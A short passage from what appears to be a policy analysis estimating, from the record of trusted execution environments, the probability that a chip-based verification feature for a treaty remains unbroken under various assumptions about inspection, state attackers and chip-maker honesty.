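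Halving the estimate again for inspection assumes that inspectors stop every physical attack, which is optimistic. The halving is based on the TEE record, in which software attacks alone produced breaks about half as often as all attacks together. A verifier that expects inspectors to miss some tampering should use a smaller reduction.

The adjusted range is therefore 13 to 57 per cent. The lower figure is for an ordinary commercial release in a building the prover controls, and the higher figure is for a well-tested feature under close guard. If a state's efforts quadruple the break rate instead of doubling it, the range drops to between 3 and 34 per cent.

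If the feature takes four years to reach enough chips for a treaty to rely on it, the chance that nobody will have broken it by then is also between 3 and 34 per cent. All these figures apply only if the chip maker is honest. If the prover controls the maker, the feature may be compromised on the day it goes on sale, and the TEE record can't be used to estimate its chance of remaining unbroken.
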